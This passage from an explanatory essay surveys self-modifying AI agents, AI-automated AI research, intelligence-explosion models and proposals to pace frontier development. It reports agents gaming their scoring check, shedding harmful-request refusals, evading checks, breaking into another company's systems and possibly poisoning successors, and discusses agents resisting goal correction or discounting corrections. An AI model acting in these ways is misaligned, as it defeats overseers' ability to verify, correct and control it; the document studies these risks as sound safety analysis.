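After 80 rounds, the agents solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, they rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Using ideas that human engineers would recognise, the agents had given themselves an editor that could replace a chosen piece of text, and had learned to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

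Self-modification accounted for only part of the gain. When the original agent did all the rewriting, the system still reached 39% on SWE-bench. By that measure, letting improved agents make the changes added 11 of the 30 percentage points. The starting agent was also deliberately basic, which left plenty of easy improvements. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 36.8% on Polyglot, only slightly above the original agent's 35.6%.

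The agents changed only the code around the model. The model's weights, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, and each agent ran in an isolated environment with a time limit. People could read every change and go back to any earlier version. In a side experiment, one variant got a perfect score by defeating the check used to score it, without solving the problem. A system that selects for a score keeps any change that raises that score, so people still have to check how each agent got its result.

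### Improving the way it improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns failures into proposals, and the agents could not alter it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hyperagents*. Their system combines an agent that does the task with another that can rewrite agents, including itself. They also applied it beyond programming, to predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and to designing rewards for training a robot.

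On new papers, the best agents predicted the decision correctly 71% of the time, compared with 63% for a hand-built reviewer. The starting agent had scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early progress was trivial. The agents also built a tool for tracking results and a memory of what earlier versions had tried. According to one note, a change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and the next version tightened its criteria.

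To test whether the agents had become better at improving agents in general, the researchers gave them an unfamiliar job, writing programs to grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, rewriting agents with experience of the earlier tasks produced graders with a median score of 0.63, compared with 0 for inexperienced agents, so the skill had carried over. But when the system could keep changing itself for 200 rounds, starting with experience led to a score of 0.64 and starting without it to 0.61, a difference that chance could explain. Experience had given the agents a head start that mostly disappeared. The researchers say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

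People again kept control of the outer loop. The agents were not allowed to alter the model's weights, the tasks or the scoring, although in a preliminary experiment they could change how the system chose parent agents. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that isolation and controlled testing may then be harder to maintain.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task, so there is no natural pause for a person to test them before the agent uses them.

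### What agents lose as they learn

All of these projects measured whether agents became more capable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how self-modification affected agents' safety, and found that safety could decline even when an agent had changed only its notes.

In one experiment, a coding agent practised on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the practice, but only 54.4% when it could use the saved strategies. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases after practice, it neither refused nor succeeded. The agent's weights did not change, and the practice problems had nothing to do with harmful code.

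A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved well for about 50 rounds of conversation, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From this it learned that refunds bring high ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. A single experience caused the change, but someone who read the agent's memory could have found the lesson and deleted it.

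Changes to the code around the model can be harder to judge. Shao and colleagues used a program that rearranges an agent's steps to make it better at coding. The best arrangement made a seemingly harmless change: it produced three answers and chose one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the choosing step favoured detailed answers, which tend to do more harm when the request is harmful.

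The figures for tools are less informative. On average across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases when they made a tool for a harmless task and then had a riskier use for it. This shows that the tools agents make are often unsafe. But the experiment did not compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool each time, so it does not show that accumulating tools makes an agent less safe.

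Training can also make an agent less safe, even when the agent generates the training material itself and none of it is explicitly harmful. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had failed. Afterwards it no longer avoided phishing websites, and its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families refused 96–99% of harmful requests before self-training and about 70–75% after 500 steps of it.

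*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent losing 1% of its safety in each generation would lose about 40% in 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Nobody would notice a drop of 1%, so developers need to compare each version with the original as well as with the one before. The calculation holds only if the loss continues at the same rate. In the self-training experiments, most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, after which it levelled off, while the customer-service agent lost nearly all its safety at once.

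The obvious precaution is to test each change before the agent adopts it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) examined such safeguards, which halved the rate at which agents adopted changes that hurt their performance, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Judgments made at the time of adoption matched later results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. The safeguards made agents less likely to adopt changes, but no better at telling good changes from bad ones.

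Shao and colleagues also tried some repairs. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised the safety score of a model that had trained itself from 59.5% to 62.75%. Neither repair restored safety to its original level. These were light interventions, mostly on models from 2025, and a developer with more time and data might do much better. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, it is still an open question whether a loop can preserve safety through repeated changes without human input.

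### Why an agent might protect its goal

Theorists had expected nearly the opposite problem. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any advanced system that pursues a goal will try to protect that goal from change, unless its designers take steps to prevent this. Such a system would change its methods freely, but it is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions still pursue it.

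Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They imagine an agent that is supposed to win at chess. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose that it has ten games left and expects to win six of them, but would win none if it stopped caring about chess. Its decision depends on how it evaluates the change:

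| How the agent evaluates the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it would stop trying to win | 6 | 0 | It keeps the goal |
| By its present goal, assuming that it would play as before | 6 | 6 | It is indifferent, and may change by accident |
| By whatever goal it would have afterwards | 6 | 10 | It replaces the goal |

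Only the first agent is safe from its own ability to change. In general terms, it values an action as

Q = E[*u* + γV(π′)]

where *u* is the immediate result, γ discounts the future, π′ is the way the agent will behave after any change, and V is the value of that behaviour. The agent scores both *u* and V by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which starts out choosing optimally by this rule will make only changes that serve its original goal equally well.

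Rationality alone may not lead an agent to protect its goals. Critics of Omohundro's argument point out that an agent that drops a goal no longer needs the means to achieve it, so means-end reasoning gives it little reason to keep the goal. In the formal account, an agent protects its goal because of how it evaluates the future, and a designer can build in that way of evaluating or leave it out.

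Building in protection against accidental changes to an agent's goal has a serious drawback. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal and try to correct it, the agent will resist for the same reason that it refused to exploit the bug. An agent meant to keep learning what people want may even rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

The agents that Shao and colleagues tested, by contrast, lost their habit of refusing harmful requests, and nothing in the results suggests that they tried to keep it. They look more like the second agent in the table, which changes itself without foreseeing how it will act afterwards. The comparison is loose, because a language model's refusals are not a utility function. A more capable agent might foresee more and so defend its goals better, which would make its behaviour more stable but harder to correct.

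### Passing today's tests and correcting tomorrow's agent

An agent could also become hard to correct without defending any goal. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a test certifies an agent as it is now, while long-term safety depends on whether people can still correct the agent it becomes. They call this property teachability. An agent might lose the ability to represent an idea such as consent, respond less to corrections, or start rejecting changes that would make it responsive again. Any of these could happen without showing in its present behaviour.

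The simplest example is an agent that learns from its success at a task and from people's corrections. It repeatedly edits its own learning rule, and each edit reduces the weight on corrections while the weight on success stays high. At first, each correction might close half of the gap between what the agent does and what people want, with each edit halving this effect.

| Edits the agent has made | Share of the gap one correction closes | Gap left after five corrections | Corrections needed to cut the gap to about 3% |
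|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 51% | 26 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 85% | 110 |

The agent's scores could stay the same or rise, because it still learns from success as much as before. People would notice the change only when they next wanted the agent to behave differently. If the agent made the edits because corrections reduced its reward, it would be quietly opposing the people who correct it. If the weight it gives to corrections shrank as a side effect of some other improvement, it would not be opposing them, but they would have just as much trouble correcting it.

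Wang and colleagues support the idea with what they call a toy experiment. They trained one simple classifier up to a fixed limit and let another continue well past it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When both received the same corrections, the first improved by 0.0050 on new examples and the second by 0.0044.

The difference between the two classifiers is very small, and the reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033 are several times larger. Neither classifier modified itself, since the second had only trained for longer. The experiment illustrates the argument but hardly supports it. Better evidence comes from research on ordinary neural networks, which can lose some of their ability to learn after long training even though they do not modify themselves. A self-modifying agent might also cause this loss itself, or repeatedly favour changes that make the loss worse.

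Wang and colleagues would let an agent adopt a change to itself only if it keeps both its performance and its ability to learn from corrections. To check that it can still learn, people could give every version the same set of corrections and measure how much each version's behaviour changes on new cases. The agent must not be able to edit this check. Nobody has shown that the method works on a large model, but it could detect a problem that an ordinary safety test would miss, without anyone having to interpret the weights.

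Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits on what an agent may do are often the best immediate defence, but point out that such limits do not help people teach the agent something new when circumstances change. Developers could restore an earlier copy of the agent, which weakens the idea of a "point of no return", but they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and they would lose whatever the agent had learned since then.

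### A vaccine that changes after release

People have already used technology that keeps changing after its makers have tested and released it. Computer viruses that rewrote their own code are one example, but the oral polio vaccine is a better one because its behaviour can change too. Albert Sabin's vaccine, in use since the early 1960s, contains live polioviruses with a few mutations that weaken them. The virus multiplies in a child's gut and can spread to other people, which often helps protect them. It also mutates as it multiplies. One of the main mutations that weaken the type 2 strain changes a single letter of its genetic code and often reverses within a couple of weeks.

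The reversal is usually harmless. The vaccine paralyses about one in every 2.7 million children who receive a first dose. But where too few people are immune, the virus can circulate for a year or more and regain its full ability to paralyse. A vaccine-derived virus caused an outbreak in Haiti and the Dominican Republic in 2000.

In 2016, after wild type 2 polio had disappeared, health authorities worldwide withdrew the type 2 strain from routine vaccination. But some of the vaccine virus was still circulating, and it caused outbreaks as fewer and fewer children were immune to it. Health workers fought these outbreaks with a vaccine containing the same live strain, which sometimes started new ones. In 2020, vaccine-derived viruses paralysed more than 1,000 children.

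Virologists redesigned the type 2 strain, and countries began using the new version in 2021. They rebuilt the region that weakens the virus so that no single mutation could restore its strength. Viruses can also swap genetic material with their relatives, so the designers moved a sequence the virus needs to copy itself next to the weakened region. A virus that swapped out the whole stretch would be unable to reproduce. They also altered the enzyme that copies the virus so that it makes fewer errors. The new strain has still reverted and caused some outbreaks, but far fewer per dose given than the old one.

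The vaccine shows that a technology can change after testing and still be controlled. Health workers could not recall the vaccine virus or stop it mutating, but they tested sewage to find it. Because it mutates at a fairly steady rate, they could estimate how long it had been spreading by counting its mutations. They also knew which mutations were dangerous. Nobody knows which changes to an AI model's weights are dangerous, and the number of changes is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has shifted.

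Mutations are also random, whereas an agent can choose its changes. If undoing a safeguard takes three particular mutations at once, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring when the virus copies itself, all three will occur together about once in a trillion copies. An agent that can read its own code could make the three corresponding edits in a single step, if it had a reason to. Like the virus, the agents in Shao and colleagues' experiments were not trying to become less safe. But they were selecting changes that made them better at their tasks, and such changes can also weaken a safeguard.

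The redesigned virus cannot easily lose its main safeguard and still reproduce. Nobody knows how to make an agent's competence depend on its safety in the same way. *SEABench* (2026) tested agents in situations designed to draw out failures, before and after they had learned from experience. After learning, the agents completed 47.2% of their tasks, up from 35.7%, but safety failures also rose, from about 24% of attempts to 32%.

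## AI that helps to build its successor

An agent that edits its own code can change within hours, but it usually keeps the same model. When AI helps developers build its successor, they replace the model itself, and the new weights come from a training run months later. As AI does more of the development work, people design and read less of what goes into the new model.

### How much of the work AI does

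By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

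Research involves more than writing code, and the evidence about the rest of it comes from narrower tests. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

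In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

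Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

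Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic did not find any part of the work that Claude does fully autonomously, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share that Claude leads was 1% in March, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They quote OpenAI as saying that it uses AI in "practically all parts of the company", but also report that its GPT-6 model fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

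OpenAI hopes to have a model that can advance AI research itself by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of that year.

Most of these figures come from companies that profit from an impression of rapid progress. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration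 to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than they should.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also credits better algorithms with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, while calling compute perhaps the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Better algorithms are harder for outsiders to detect than new data centres.

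### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described where such a loop might lead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

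An explosion follows from Good's premises only with the added assumption that improvements do not get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Suppose the first successor is 50% better than the original, the next is 25% better than that, and so on, with the percentage gain halving each time. The machines would keep improving forever but never become two and a half times as good as the original.

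In another respect he assumed more than he needed to. An AI model that is good at AI research can speed it up without surpassing people at everything.

### A model of the feedback loop

Researchers express Good's missing premise as a number, *r*, which they call the returns to research effort. Doubling the total research that has gone into AI software multiplies the software's quality by 2 to the power *r*, so when *r* is 1, the quality also doubles.

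Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each month rises in proportion to the software's quality. This is reasonable if quality means efficiency, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of quality then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before, but twice as many researchers are working on it. The time it takes, compared with the doubling before, is

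2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take this long:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | All further doublings fit within about 21 months of the start |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Progress keeps a steady pace |
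| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | Progress slows down |

With *r* at 2, the formula gives unlimited improvement in a finite time, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues explain that such formulas break down at the extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a limited speed. *r* must eventually fall below 1, but the software could improve a great deal first. Four doublings would make it 16 times as good in little more than 15 months.

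### What is known about r

Nobody has measured *r* with AI doing all the research, because AI does not yet do all of it. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But for two of the three areas, the 90% intervals extend below 1. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, which covers everything from a marked slowdown to an explosion.

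Using the average of the central estimates and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their version of the model separates two things that *r* combines: how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The averages they use imply that doubling the workforce would multiply the pace of progress by about 2.6. This is surprisingly high, since they also warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, and ideas became harder to find as quickly as they estimate, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. Changing only one estimate is a crude test, because both come from the same data, but it shows how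 much the forecast depends on poorly known numbers.

The historical estimates could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools, which would make *r* too low. Researchers also have to guess how much labour went into the work, which Ho and Whitfill did by counting the people who had published papers in each area.

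### Experiments, training runs and the slowest step

The feedback model treats research as labour, but AI researchers also need computers to test ideas. If they can learn what works from small experiments, a larger AI workforce can make progress with the computers it already has. But if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but the benefits of other methods appear only at large scale.

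Training data may also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but in a field such as biology, checking an answer may require a slow and costly experiment. A large training run can also take three months or more, even if AI writes the code for it quickly.

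When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit how fast the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, the research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic already has such a bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

Employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. If both figures were right, roughly 45% of the original work would not have sped up. Infobae reports that METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence, so the calculation is only an illustration. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during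 the assessment and it had no confidence in this conclusion.

These bottlenecks make it less likely that progress will suddenly become ten times as fast. They are less reassuring about control, because one of them is people checking the work, which a company in a hurry has a reason to remove.

### Who checks the work

As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a fault, and Chan and colleagues expect them to lose some of the expertise needed to fix it. Bainbridge saw the same thing happen to plant operators. In AI research the consequences could last longer, because an unnoticed fault in one model may affect the next one.

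Anthropic was running more than 30,000 research and engineering agents at once when it measured its oversight of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Automated monitors examined more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000. People can still check the blocked decisions, since one person spending 30 seconds on each could read them all in about 180 hours, but it is much harder to find decisions that the monitors should have blocked and didn't.

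Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company applied this reviewer to old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past its engineers and caused incidents on its website. In an international agenda for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

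A model with the wrong aims could "poison" its successor, in Chan and colleagues' phrase. It might do this deliberately, for example by choosing training examples that favour those aims, or without intending to. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which made later cheating more likely. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent while people understand it less. These outcomes remain possibilities, and the same process could also spread improvements. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents that covered 97% of the distance were working on a safety problem.

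Developers have to test every new model afresh, and they can do so only if they have time. In the example with *r* at 2, they would have about four months to study the first improved system before the next one arrived, but only about six weeks for the fourth. How well they can test a system in that time also depends on their resources. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing to safety.

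### Attempts to slow the loop

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. He wanted AI companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to agree on limits, and the United States to seek an understanding with China.

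On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

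The delay applies to only one company while its competitors can continue, so the world may gain much less than six weeks. Amodei may still be right that the delay hurts his company considerably.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without people taking part. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is meanwhile trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

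A wait in every generation would impose a minimum delay on each one, as late neutrons do in a reactor, while a single pause would delay the loop only once. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take about 20 months. A single six-week pause would extend that to about 21 and a half months. If developers waited three months after each doubling and made no progress in the meantime, ten doublings would take about 50 months. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because developers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

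Developers would also need to agree on what counts as a much more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not go below each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objects that a later stage of training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities, while its o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine several measures, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

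Outside evaluators could check that companies keep to such limits, but companies have secrets to protect. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

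The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic's later delay shows that one company may slow down a little on its own, but he has a point about the industry as a whole. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also says that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind their arms treaties.

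## Whether the differences add up to a new kind of problem

A slower pace of development would give people more time to test each AI model, but whether time is enough depends on what kind of problem they face. Against the six questions, the eight cases compare as follows:

| Case | Can people predict it? | See what it does? | Act in time? | Stop it without its opposing them? | Recall it once it has spread? | Rely on earlier tests? |
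|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The apprentice's broom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with the right word | Yes, one command stops every copy | Yes |
| Fire | In general, but extreme fires poorly | Usually | Usually, except fast fires | Yes | Only fire by fire | For materials, less so for landscapes |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes, if operators know the design | Through instruments that can mislead | Yes, below prompt critical | Yes, but heat continues after shutdown | Fallout no, though it does not copy itself | Until the fuel ages, in ways physicists can calculate |
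| Ordinary software | Often not in practice | If someone reads the alarms | Often not | Mostly, and any resistance follows a person's script | Slowly, machine by machine | Until someone changes the code or its surroundings |
| AI agents at work | Roughly | Partly, as there is too much to read | Not when one command does the damage | Mostly, but some work around restrictions | The agent yes, many of its actions no | Only as a weak guide |
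| OpenAI's test agents | OpenAI did not | Staff saw signs but misread them | There was time, but nobody used it | They evaded checks, with no known resistance to shutdown | Yes, after a search | Notes changed their behaviour while the model stayed fixed |
| Agents that rewrite themselves | Not reliably | Code and notes yes, weights no | Yes, if they pause between versions | So far, though theory gives reasons for doubt | Yes, while people keep old versions | No |
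| AI that builds its successor | Overall performance better than behaviour | Less, as people do less of the work | Yes, while training takes months | Unknown for future models | Only while the weights stay private | Each model needs new tests |

Many of AI's worrying features also appeared in earlier technologies, so none of those features alone can make AI a new kind of problem. Fires, chain reactions and the Morris worm all amplified themselves. Knight Capital's software traded faster than its staff could respond, and nobody could recall the worm or the fallout from Chernobyl. There are even precedents for change after testing, since reactor fuel changes as it ages and the weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can mutate.

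The AI agents stand out because they choose their actions to reach a goal, may oppose correction with tactics that nobody wrote for them, and can choose how to change themselves. Samuel's program chose its moves and adjusted its own weights, but only to play checkers. No system in the table has yet combined all three traits in a strong form. OpenAI's agents made their own plans and evaded checks, but their model stayed fixed while they ran. The agents that rewrote themselves did so mostly within limits that people had set.

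People also choose, resist and learn, and other people have long experience of controlling them. A bank can control a dishonest clerk partly because he works no faster than the auditor, cannot copy himself and fears prison. An AI agent could combine the clerk's resourcefulness with software's speed and ability to spread. The main disagreement is whether that combination would defeat the older methods or just make them harder to apply.

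### The first try that matters

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a new kind of problem. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they divide AI development at the point where a system becomes able to kill everyone or to resist being changed. Developers have to align the system before that point, and the alignment has to hold afterwards. They cannot test the alignment after that point, because a failed test might leave nobody to learn from it.

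An AI's good behaviour while it has no chance of seizing power proves little about what it would do if it had one. This problem has been compared with making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first try him out as the mock dictator of a town, but his good behaviour there would prove little, since the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out. Researchers could trick an AI into believing that it has a chance to seize power, but a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about. They could also try to read its internal states. To apply what they learned to a later system, they would need a theory of how such states change as AI becomes more capable or builds its successors, and that theory would be untested.

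Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) adds the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander sent to Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The mistake had disabled the system the engineers needed to correct it. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent could similarly stop learning from corrections while still performing well.

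Viking 1 also shows that engineers have had only one try before. They have landed other probes too, and one reply to Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that both sides in a war get a single try and one of them often wins. Having a single try makes success less likely but does not rule it out. The case for a new kind of problem therefore depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's other claims, that people understand AI far less well than NASA understood its probes and that a superintelligent system would have aims of its own.

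*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* lists ten ways in which AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Some concern the technology, since nuclear weapons do not make plans, copy themselves or improve themselves. Others concern people, since world leaders agree that nuclear war would be a disaster and venture capitalists do not fund tenfold yearly growth in nuclear stockpiles. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI could in one respect be easier to manage than a reactor, because designers who fully understood an AI could choose how it thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of fission. They believe that nobody is close to that understanding.

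Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that this list is only another analogy and counters with his own, that nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives while superintelligence would descend mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. That answer was reasonable in 2025, but it is weaker now that models from the same line have broken into other companies' computers.

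### A willing agent that is too fast to steer

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, compares people controlling AI to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company (*Control Inversion*, 2025). His argument would hold even if developers solved alignment. Clark (2025), who co-founded one of the companies Aguirre is warning about, found the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435*.

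While this executive sleeps for eight hours, her staff work 400 hours each, or ten ordinary weeks. If she takes ten minutes to answer an email, the sender waits more than eight hours. If she can settle 20 questions in a working day, her staff get one decision from her every two and a half of their own working days. Even if nobody rebels, her staff want to do their jobs, so they find ways to decide without her, and she ends up approving plans she has had no time to understand.

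In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025), Aguirre imagined an agent a thousand times as fast as a person, told to invent a fusion reactor. The agent might need to know whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If its owner took one minute to reply, the wait would be like almost 17 hours for the agent, so it would probably guess. Aguirre therefore distinguishes being safe from being in control. Children with good parents, for example, are safe but do not control their parents.

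He says people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He expects all of these to become harder as the gap in speed and complexity grows.

If speed alone were the problem, people could control a system by making it wait for their approval, but as Aguirre says, it would then run only as fast as the person who approves. The slow executive could keep control by making everyone wait, but her company would then lose to a faster one. Adding supervisors would help less than adding crews at a large fire, because fifty people cannot think through one difficult question fifty times as fast as one person. People could have an equally fast AI do the supervising, but then they would have to know that they could trust it. This is Aguirre's best reason for thinking that familiar methods will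 fail in principle.

He does allow that people might theoretically keep control of superintelligence by building formally verified systems and expanding their capabilities gradually, although this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. He would rather have narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, than systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once. His conclusion that control is essentially unattainable is therefore mainly about the kind of AI that companies are now trying to build.

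### Intelligence, power and institutions

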